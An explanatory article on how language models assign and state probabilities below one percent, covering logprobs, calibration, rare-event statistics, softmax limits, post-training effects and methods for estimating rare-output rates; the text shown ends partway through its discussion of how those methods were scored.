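# How language models express and represent probabilities below one percent

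## Tokens, stated numbers and events: the three kinds of probability

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, how likely it is that a drug will cause a rare reaction, a dam will fail, or two countries will go to war this year. A good answer is often below one percent. A model can represent such a small probability in the weight it gives to each possible next piece of text, which it computes whether or not anyone has asked about chance, or in a number it writes in its answer, such as "0.01%". These two probabilities can differ from each other and from how often the event really happens. Below one percent, even a hundredfold difference can be easy to miss because it amounts to less than one percentage point.

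### From logits to logprobs

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. They generate one token at a time. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

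The scores are called logits. They are ordinary real numbers, positive or negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. If u_i is the logit of token i, then

p_i = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + … + exp(u_V))

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to 7.49, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

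If we add a fifth word with a logit of −7.2, its exponential is about 0.00075, so it gets a probability of about 0.0001, or 0.01%, and the other four probabilities barely change. A logit about eight points below the top one is enough to give a token a probability of one in ten thousand. Since an exponential is never zero, every token in the vocabulary gets some probability, and in a real model most get a very small one. These low-probability tokens make up the tail of the distribution, and the next section discusses how accurate their probabilities are.

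Small token probabilities depend heavily on the temperature, a number by which the software divides every logit before applying the softmax. Users can often choose it. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. It would also lower the probability of the fifth word from one in 10,000 to about three in 100 million. A very small token probability therefore means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

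Software usually reports token probabilities as logprobs, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A logprob of 0 stands for 100%, −4.6 for 1%, −6.9 for 0.1% and −9.2 for 0.01%. Raising e to the power of the logprob gives the probability. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, gives an example in which one candidate token after the words "My least" has a logprob of −9.127, which the guide converts to 0.01%. The guide's code rounds percentages to two decimal places, so tokens with logprobs of −16.0 and −18.75 both appear as 0.0%, although their probabilities are about one in 9 million and one in 139 million.

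Logprobs add along a sequence because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. Two tokens at 1% each make a phrase at 0.01%. A long sentence can therefore have a tiny probability even if each word was a fairly natural choice, and that low probability is not evidence about whether the sentence is true. Access to logprobs is also limited. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, report that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. A very improbable token would usually be missing from that list.

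### One question, three numbers

Suppose a backup pump fails to start once in every 10,000 attempts. Someone describes the pump to a language model and asks, "Will it fail the next time we switch it on? Answer Yes or No." The model answers "No", but it gives the token "Yes" a probability of, say, 0.3%, which is a token probability.

The user then asks for the chance of failure as a percentage, and the model writes "0.01%", which is a stated probability. It happens to be right here, but the model could have written "1%" just as fluently. The written figure is also made of tokens, which have their own probabilities. The model might have had a 40% chance of writing "0.01%" and a 30% chance of writing "0.1%". Those percentages are the chances of the model writing each figure, not of the pump failing.

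The third number is the event probability, the one in 10,000. It is a property of the pump and doesn't depend on any language model. Testing either of the model's numbers requires a reference rate, which is a measured or agreed frequency to compare it with. Here, that rate would come from the plant's maintenance records.

The probability a model gives to "Yes" can differ from the probability that the pump fails, even if the model knows about pumps. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) separates three distributions that are easy to confuse: how people would continue a text, what a good answer to a question would be, and what happens in the world. Its example is a biased coin that lands heads more often than tails. A forecaster who wants to be right as often as possible should call heads every time, so the best distribution over answers puts 100% on heads, whatever the coin's exact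 bias. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the pump, because "No" is the correct answer 9,999 times in 10,000. A model trained purely to answer correctly should give "Yes" a probability of zero, and giving it 0.01%, the pump's actual probability of failure, would strictly be a small mistake.

Rewording a prompt can also change the probability of a phrase without changing the probability of its meaning. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a medical model that assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". When the prompt is reworded with the same information, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The combined probability of an urgent answer is still 0.60, but the probability of "urgent review" falls by more than half.

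The stated number avoids the coin problem. Wagner and Abend call it a second-order prediction because the model is asked for the probability itself. The accurate answer is then that probability, so aiming for accuracy does not push the number towards zero. They do not claim that current models do this well. Dixon notes that a stated number may also reflect rounding or instruction-following habits. He treats the phrase probability and the stated number as separate measurements, and does not assume that either equals the other or the quantity of interest.

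Developers' documentation is less precise on this point. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes logprobs as "a direct measure of the model's confidence". That description is fair for someone who is sorting headlines into categories and wants to send the doubtful ones to a human. OpenAI cautions that such a figure measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct. Reading a 0.01% token probability for "Yes" as a one-in-10,000 chance of mechanical failure goes well beyond either guide, because it treats the probability of a word as the probability of a physical event without evidence that the two match.

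### Ratio error and log-odds

People write small probabilities in several notations, and mixing them up is an easy mistake with serious consequences. Each row below shows one value in five forms.

| Percentage | Decimal | Frequency | Scientific notation | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1e-1 | −2.2 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1e-2 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1e-3 | −6.9 |
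| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 1e-4 | −9.2 |
| 0.001% | 0.00001 | 1 in 100,000 | 1e-5 | −11.5 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For the pump, the odds of failure are 1 to 9,999, so the log-odds are about −9.2. Below one percent, 1 − p is so close to one that log-odds and logprobs are nearly equal. Statisticians also call log-odds the "logit", but the network's raw scores are called logits too. If "Yes" and "No" were the only tokens in the vocabulary, the raw score for "Yes" minus the raw score for "No" would be exactly the log-odds of "Yes".

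The log-odds in the table's last column fall by about 2.3 for each tenfold drop in probability. In percentage points, the distance from 1% to 0.01% is 0.99, about the same as the distance from 51% to 50%. An error of one point near 50% rarely matters, but a plant that switches on its pumps a million times should expect 100 failures at a rate of 0.01% and 10,000 at 1%. The ratio error, which is the estimate divided by the reference rate, shows this difference. If the pump's reference rate is 0.01%, an estimate of 1% has a ratio error of 100, while an estimate of 51% for a fair coin has a ratio error of 1.02. Underestimates have ratio errors below one, so an estimate of 0.0001% for the pump has a ratio error of 0.01. An estimate of 0% has a ratio error of zero and log-odds of minus infinity, and multiplying it by any correction factor still gives 0%.

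This ratio affects decisions. An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The St. Petersburg Paradox*). *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses catastrophes that could kill a billion people. A 1% chance of such a catastrophe counts as ten million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance as 100,000. Someone who ignores every risk below 0.1% would act on the 1% chance but disregard the 0.01% chance.

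### Calibration and the cost of checking

A set of probabilities is calibrated if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. Wagner and Abend give the usual definition for answers, which is that those a model gives with confidence p should be correct with a probability of about p. For stated probabilities of events, roughly one in 10,000 of the events that a model puts at 0.01% should occur. Calibration is a property of a collection of estimates, so a single pump's failure or clean start neither refutes nor confirms an estimate of 0.01%. Calibrated estimates are also not necessarily useful. If a few old pumps caused all the failures in a large fleet, a model that gave every pump the fleet's average failure rate would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the maintenance crew identify the pumps most likely to fail.

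A few hundred questions are enough to check calibration at 50%, but they show almost nothing at 0.01%. Suppose a model writes "1%" for each of a hundred independent events whose true probability is 0.01%, so every estimate is 100 times too high. Most likely none of the events will occur. But there would be a 37% chance of that even if 1% were correct, so it is weak evidence that the model was wrong.

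If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of one in 10,000, a batch of 50 trials will not contain the event 99.5% of the time, and a careless reader may conclude that it never happens. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this the "empty-tail artifact".

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the conventional 95% upper bound on its rate is the value of p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no occurrences. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this bound to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, at a time when people were tempted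 to conclude from reports of new endoscopic operations with no deaths that there would never be any.

To bound the pump's failure rate at one in 10,000, 3/n must equal 0.0001, which requires about 30,000 starts without a failure. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact formula, log(0.05)/log(1 − ε) rounded up, where ε is the bound. The formula gives 29,956 starts for the pump, and 299 trials for a bound of 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 299 for safety tests of AI models.

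Even a plan for 30,000 trials is optimistic, because it allows no failures. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* works out a case in which the true rate is 0.5% and the aim is to show that it is below 1%. Although the claim is true, the required run without failures occurs only about 22% of the time. The chance is the same for a pump that fails once in 20,000 starts. An engineer who wanted a good chance of proving the claim would need more trials and a rule that allows a few failures.

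Kaur explains the difficulty by how far test results shift the odds between two possible harm rates. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful output, the odds shift by a factor of nearly 14 towards a rate of 0.5% and away from 1%. The same result shifts the odds towards 0.005% and away from 0.01% by a factor of only about 1.03. One harmful output among the 520 would shift those odds almost twofold towards 0.01%. These figures assume that the trials are roughly independent, so they would not hold for near-copies of a single prompt.

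The bound also applies to the model's own output. Wagner and Abend point out that when a company does not release logprobs, one can often approximate them by sampling many answers and counting how often each token appears. But a token that never appears in 1,000 samples may still have a probability as high as 0.3%.

The value 3/n is an upper bound, and using it as an estimate would be a mistake. A thousand starts without a failure give a bound of 0.3%, thirty times the pump's real failure rate, so an engineer who used 0.3% in a cost calculation would overspend. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds, chosen to be conservative, can backfire in later predictions and decisions, and recommends also using other knowledge about the event.

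Often that other knowledge is the only basis for comparison. Some reference rates follow from a mechanism. For example, Toney-Wails and Wails use 0.27% as the chance of any particular date when someone picks a month and day at random, which can be calculated without repeated trials. Other rates come from hospital registers or insurance records large enough to contain many rare events. Neither kind of source is available for a war between two named countries, so the best available comparison is an estimate that experts have agreed on. If a model's estimate differs from theirs by a factor of ten, either could be wrong.

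## How a model assigns small probabilities to tokens

A token's reference rate is how often it follows a given stretch of text. Training pushes the model's token probabilities towards these rates, but the rarest tokens appear in few examples and barely affect the training loss.

A model computes a token's logit by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. One list, the hidden state, encodes the text so far. The other belongs to the token and stays the same in every context. The softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals e raised to the gap between their logits. A token whose logit is 9.2 below that of a dominant token gets a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The same gap gives a much smaller probability when no token dominates. If a thousand tokens share the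 top logit, each has a probability of about 0.1%, and a token 9.2 below them gets about 1 in 10 million.

### Rare continuations and common tokens

During training, the loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, starts from the probabilities that would minimize the average loss on the training text. Each is the number of times the token followed a context, divided by the number of times the context occurred. A model that copied these probabilities would give zero to every continuation missing from its training text, and its loss would be infinite the first time one appeared in new text. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue that models therefore place a little probability on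 every token.

Counts are a poor guide to small probabilities. A continuation with a true frequency of 0.01% appears on average once in 10,000 occurrences of its context, and most contexts of 20 tokens or more occur only once in the training data. The model therefore has to generalise from similar contexts, and minimising the average loss does little to make the resulting estimates accurate. If a token's true frequency is 0.01%, giving it 0.1% adds about 0.0007 to the average loss, and giving it 0.001% adds about 0.00014. The total loss on ordinary web text is around 2 per token, so a tenfold error in either direction barely changes it.

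Izzo measured how far real models depart from the counts, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Izzo tested Pythia, a family of public models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 84,000 strings from its training text, chosen to cover short and long, rare and common contexts. For a fifth of the strings, the distance was at most 0.0056, which Izzo describes as an almost perfect match. Even a distance this small allows large relative errors on rare tokens. A model could give 0.5% to a token with a true frequency of 0.01%, which is 50 times too high, and stay within that distance.

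Most of the worst matches were contexts that occurred only once or twice, where the counts are unreliable. The more surprising failures were contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences. Among these, the 12-billion-parameter model did worse the more varied the real continuations were, with a rank correlation of 0.81. One example is the Java code "@Expose private String", which occurs 14,151 times and can precede almost any variable name. The real continuations are about as spread out as an even choice among 310 tokens, but the model's distribution is as spread out as an even choice among 1,000.

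Some of the excess probability goes to tokens that are common everywhere. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) notes that many output layers add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's logit. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so the output is the product of one distribution that depends on the context and another that does not, rescaled to sum to one. The paper proposes setting the second distribution to the overall frequency of each token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that when a trained model is more uncertain, and its output distribution is therefore flatter, that distribution tends to be closer to the overall token frequencies. Certain neurons push it closer or further away. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the hidden state, which is spread over many entries and which those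 neurons write to. After an unfamiliar passage, a common word such as "the" may therefore get a higher probability than a rare technical term, mostly because it is common.

### The softmax bottleneck

The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. In one set of models from *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), it has at most 4,096 entries for a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. If the hidden state has length D, a table of logits with one row per context and one column per token has rank at most D, so every row is a combination of at most D basic patterns. The model therefore cannot set all 49,152 logits independently. Any change to the hidden state that raises one rare token's logit also moves the logits of other tokens with similar vectors. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) summarises it as a cap on the distributions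 that the output layer can represent.

The cap hardly matters for the most probable token. Godey and Artzi prove that a hidden state with two entries can give the top token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the vocabulary size. If the bottleneck does reduce accuracy, it should do so mainly for lower-ranked tokens.

Izzo tested whether the rank limit explains the mismatch with the counts by fitting two free tables of numbers in place of a transformer. The product of the tables had a rank of 2,560, the limit for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The tables matched the counts far better than even the largest real model did, so the rank limit alone cannot explain the mismatch. The comparison favors the tables, which had to fit only 84,000 contexts, while Pythia made about 300 billion predictions in training. The match was also measured by total variation distance,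 which is barely affected by errors on tokens with probabilities below 0.01%, so the result does not rule out an effect on those tokens.

Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck does more damage during training. After each prediction, the training algorithm computes a correction for every logit and passes the corrections back to the rest of the network through the output layer, which reduces them to D numbers per position. In five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this step removed 95% to 99% of the correction signal's size. To test whether this loss could prevent learning, Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A transformer can represent this language perfectly. With a hidden state of 576 entries, their model learned it for small vocabularies but failed at 131,072 symbols, even though each symbol appeared about 300 times.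 Learning can therefore fail even when the rank limit doesn't stop a model from representing the language, but the experiment did not measure the accuracy of small probabilities in ordinary text.

### How accurate the tail is

Early measurements found errors in both directions. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, added up the probabilities that translation systems gave to low-probability tokens and compared the total with how often those tokens were correct. Two systems built on LSTMs, an older type of network, gave these tokens too little probability and the top tokens too much. A transformer did the opposite, but this may come from its training rather than its architecture. Its training targets assigned 90% to the correct token and spread the other 10% over the rest of the vocabulary, which trains a model to give unlikely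 tokens more probability.

In translation, as in other uses of natural language, the true probability of each token is unknown. To get around this, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new LSTM and GPT-2 models on a million sentences from this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 others. The new models underestimated the probability of most of these sentences, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences.

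Some of that underestimation is unavoidable. The average of ln(true probability) − ln(model probability) over sentences drawn from the true language is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model, so such a model underestimates these sentences on average. The more informative findings are that the error grows as sentences get rarer and that the models shift probability from rare but well-formed sentences to nonsense. LeBrun and colleagues found this shift by damaging the test sentences with up to 30 random edits, such as swapping or deleting tokens. As the damage increased, the models went from underestimating the sentences' probabilities to overestimating them.

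Increasing the training data to 30 million sentences reduced the error at first, but it then levelled off. Errors in long sentences were also worse than the average error per token would predict. The models were small by current standards, and the results are for whole sentences, many with probabilities far below one in a trillion. They do not give the ratio error for a single token at 0.01%.

Measuring that error requires a check on every token's probability. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, but it looks only at the top token. A separate calculation for each token runs out of data. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, found that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared only one to ten times. They therefore pooled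 all tokens by probability. Their measure is

Full-ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |A_m − C_m|

where N is the number of positions in the text and n_m is the number of token probabilities that fall in bin m. C_m is the average of those probabilities, and A_m is the fraction of those tokens that actually came next. Pooling made the measure much steadier. When they varied the number of bins from 5 to 500, it varied by about 8% in relative terms, compared with over 40% for the token-by-token version.

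Full-ECE still provides little information about probabilities below one percent because its bins have equal width. With ten bins, all probabilities from 0 to 10% share a bin, and even with 500, the lowest bin runs from 0 to 0.2%. At every position the probabilities sum to one and exactly one token comes next, so the overestimates and underestimates across all bins must cancel. The error in the lowest bin is therefore the combined error of the other bins with its sign reversed, and it does not show how the model divides probability among rare tokens.

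Bins evenly spaced in log-odds would separate 0.1% from 0.01%. Testing calibration on tokens would need less data than testing it on real-world events, since each position supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If a model assigned a probability of about 0.01% to 100 tokens at each of 90,000 positions, around 900 of them should turn out to be the next token, which is plenty for comparing predicted and observed frequencies. Kumar and Sarawagi's plots come closest to such a test, but they cover translation systems from 2019 or earlier.

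The evidence for newer models is indirect. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested 45 public base models (models without chat training) with up to 72 billion parameters. They fitted corrections that took only the model's own probabilities as input, then measured how much these reduced the loss on texts not used for fitting. No such correction could help a perfectly calibrated model. They tried a single temperature, a separate scale and offset for each token, and a small neural network. None reduced the loss by as much as 0.34%.

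This is good evidence that base models have no large calibration errors where most of the probability lies, but weaker evidence about the tail. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a small gain does not put an upper limit on the remaining error, because a better correction might reveal more. The loss also changes very little when small probabilities are wrong. If at every position a model gave a probability of 0.001% to one token whose true probability was 0.01%, the loss would rise by about 0.04 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the estimated gain from the token-by-token correction was 0.12 thousandths of a bit, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.21, so an error of that kind could easily go unnoticed.

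### Errors over long texts and the removal of the tail

Tail tokens rarely matter individually, but they do matter collectively. If they hold a combined 0.1% of the probability at each step, a model writing 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. That token then becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied how such errors build up in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They compared a model's entropy, the average of −ln p over text it generates, with its loss, the average of −ln p over human text. The two should be equal in a well-calibrated model. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages, stories and code, using 5,000 examples of each. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of generated text kept rising, meaning that the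 models assigned lower and lower probabilities, on average, to the tokens they generated.

Larger models did little better on the Wikipedia passages and stories, and moderately better on code. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which any token seen only once in training derails the text. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of generating such a token falls with the number of training examples m as m^(1/α − 1). For code, α is about 1.5, so cutting the chance tenfold takes about 1,000 times as much data. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, and more data barely helps because each new batch contains new rare words. If the exponent on m were −0.10, a tenfold cut would take ten billion times as much data.

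Software suppresses the tail when it generates text, for example by lowering the temperature or using truncated sampling. A temperature of T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.5 turns a ratio of 1e-4 into 1e-8. Truncated sampling sets the probability of some tokens to exactly zero and scales up the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

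Truncation can make a small probability impossible to recover from samples. In the backup pump example, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.3% and "No" nearly all the rest. With top-p sampling at 0.95, the software keeps only "No", so "Yes" never appears, no matter how many times a user asks.

Hewitt and colleagues explain why removing the tail improves text. They describe a model's output as a mixture,

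P_model = λ × P_true + (1 − λ) × Q

where Q spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary and λ is close to 1. Truncation tries to undo this smoothing by removing the tokens that P_true would never produce. With a λ of 0.8 and a vocabulary of 50,000, smoothing gives each impossible token only about one in 250,000, so any token well above that level should be a real continuation. Top-p sampling removes many such tokens. After "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" 96%, and top-p sampling at 0.95 discards every other name. Hewitt and colleagues proposed a cutoff of about 0.09% instead, which drops further when the distribution is flat. Their rule keeps more plausible words, but when the model is confident it still removes every token at 0.01%.

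The paper describes the mixture as an idealisation. A nearly uniform Q also fits poorly with the evidence that uncertain models shift probability towards common tokens. If the smoothing favours common words, a common word that makes no sense in the context could have a higher probability than a rare word that does.

Cao and colleagues found that suppressing the tail by lowering the temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced the entropy of generated text but increased the loss on human text, since people do use improbable words. They prove that a method could in theory correct the entropy without raising the loss, but the procedure they describe requires too much computation to be practical.

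### What post-training changes

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Cao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had lower entropy and higher loss on human text than their base versions. The largest instruction-tuned models had entropy below their loss, so they were overconfident about text in general.

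Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affect small probabilities differently. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning mainly raised the lowest token probabilities on the training set and hardly changed the highest. Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO moved token probabilities towards both extremes, so more tokens ended up with very low probabilities. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found a similar narrowing of the distribution at the first token of an answer, where entropy fell steadily during reinforcement learning from human feedback.

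Reinforcement learning seldom turns a low-probability token into the model's first choice. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured the base model's probability for the new top token at the positions where training had changed the distribution most. Only about 5% of these tokens had started with a probability below 1% when the training method was DAPO, and almost none had when it was SimpleRL. In a test on mathematical text, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that 99.8% of the total change from training occurred in the half of positions where the model was least certain. That test followed only the model's most probable path, so it could not show what happened to low-probability alternatives.

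Further training can widen the distribution again. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on prompts that asked for random draws from known mathematical distributions. When the models later generated something at random, they used a range of first tokens 10 to 100 times as wide. A token's probability of 0.01% in a chatbot may therefore reflect post-training as much as the frequencies in the original training text, so calibration results for base models may not apply to chatbots.

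### Number formats and short lists

In theory the softmax never gives exactly zero, but computers store its inputs and outputs with limited precision. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so each step in a logit changes the token's probability by a factor of e^0.125, or about 13%. Between 32 and 64, the steps double to 0.25, and each changes the probability by about 28%. Two tokens with slightly different logits can end up with identical probabilities, and converting the logits to a more precise format afterwards does not restore the lost digits. These errors are small compared with a tenfold error in the probability, but they make the later digits of a logprob meaningless.

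Subtraction causes a more serious problem. Just below 1, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a probability of 0.9999 rounds to 1, and computing the tail as one minus the top token's probability gives zero. Reading the small probability directly is safer, because bfloat16 keeps as many significant digits for 0.0001 as for 1. Float16, another common 16-bit format, still rounds anything below about 3e-8 to zero. Logprobs avoid this, since any of these formats can represent a value like −20. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran their models in a 32-bit format, where logits between 16 and 32 are only about two millionths apart.

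An interface that returns only the 20 most probable tokens gives an upper bound on the probability of every other token. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.01%, no missing token can be more probable than that. If the 20 listed tokens add up to 99.8%, the missing ones share 0.2%. The list gives no lower bound, so a missing token could have a probability of one in 20,000 or one in 20 billion. Users also need to know whether the software computed the logprobs before or after applying temperature and truncation, because a token removed by truncation may have had a probability well above 0.01% in the model's original output. With an open-weight model, anyone can avoid both problems by computing the full distribution.

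## Measuring how often a model produces a very rare output

Anyone with full access to a model can compute the probability of a token after a single prompt, however small that probability is. Measuring how often the model gives a particular output across many prompts is much harder. In the backup pump example, "No" was the most probable answer, so software that always picks the most probable token would produce it every time. Other descriptions of the pump might make "Yes" the most probable token, but if only one description in 100 million did so, a tester trying descriptions at random would probably never find it.

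Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. It involves a distribution D of inputs, a model M, and a property C that equals 1 if an output has it and 0 if not. The rare-output rate is

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

The simplest estimate of the rate is the fraction of n random inputs that produce the rare output. If the rate is far below 1/n, this fraction is almost always zero, whether the rate is 10^-10 or 10^-20. When the fraction is zero, the 3/n upper bound on the rate is also the same in both cases.

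Researchers measure how often a model produces a very rare output by running the model or examining its internal activity, not by asking it for the rate. Their results therefore don't show whether the model could report the rate, but a measured rate could serve as the reference in a test of that ability.

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. The rare output was a particular token having the highest logit of the 48,262 in the vocabulary. They used eight input distributions, each 21 to 34 tokens long:

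- hexadecimal characters
- capitalized word fragments from Python code
- Python tokens ending with a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
- "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation
- English words
- Spanish words
- a pattern such as "A for American R for Return", with random words for the letters

They drew the random tokens independently, so most inputs were jumbles of words or symbols.

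To obtain reference rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution with rates between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and limited each method to about 2^16 (65,536) model runs. In that many runs, ordinary sampling has a 0.65% chance of finding even one input that produces a token with a rate of 10^-7.

### Importance sampling

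Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which triggering inputs are more common, and weights the results to correct for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, then

Pr[M(x) = t] = average over x drawn from q of (p(x)/q(x)) × 1[M(x) = t]

where t is the target token and 1[M(x) = t] equals 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise.

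Suppose each input has three tokens, and each token is independently "!" with a probability of 1%. The model outputs the target only after "!!!", so the true rate is 0.01^3, or one in a million. If we raise the probability of "!" to 50%, one input in eight is "!!!", and we weight each one by (0.01/0.5)^3, or 0.000008, to correct for the change. A sample of 1,000 inputs should contain about 125 of them, which gives an estimate of 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or one in a million. The standard error is about 8% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 143 million inputs to be as precise.

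The method can fail badly if the new distribution misses some of the triggers. Suppose "???" also produces the target, and "?" originally has a probability of 3% per position. The true rate is then 28 in a million. If the new distribution gives "?" a probability of only 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 inputs will almost never include "???", and the estimate will usually be near one in a million, 1/28 of the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because about one such sample in a million would include "???" and give an estimate of about 27, far above the maximum possible probability of 1.

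Wu and Hilton proposed two ways to find a good q. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit. It makes helpful tokens more likely, draws new inputs, and repeats. Because it chooses the token at each position separately, it can miss combinations of tokens, such as when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens match.

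Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs. Its sampling distribution q(x) is proportional to p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T), where p(x) is the input's original probability, M_t(x) is the target's logit, and T controls how strongly the search favors high logits. The method can't sample from q directly, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step, it uses gradients to propose replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q in the long run.

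### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling requires finding inputs that trigger the output, which is sometimes infeasible even when the rate is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

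Activation extrapolation applies this idea to a model's internal activity. The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on ordinary inputs. It then fits a bell curve to these gaps to estimate how often the gap would be zero.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the hidden states just before the output layer for 65,536 random inputs and transforms them so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then finds the shortest vector that would make the target the top token, and splits each hidden state into a part along that direction and a remainder. Pairing every part with every remainder gives about 4.3 billion artificial hidden states. QLD estimates the target's probability as the fraction of these that would produce it. Sorting allows them to be counted without checking every pair.

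If the two parts contribute equally to the target, QLD needs about 1/√r samples to detect a rate r, compared with 1/r for ordinary sampling. For a rate of 10^-8, that is about 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. The pairing treats the two parts as independent, but they can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved but then levelled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption limits it.

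### Which methods won

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the reference rate and s is the estimate, the loss is

r/s − ln(r/s) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true rate, and it is larger for underestimates. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each method's estimate s with as^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss against the known rates. They tested each adjustment on tokens left out of the fit.

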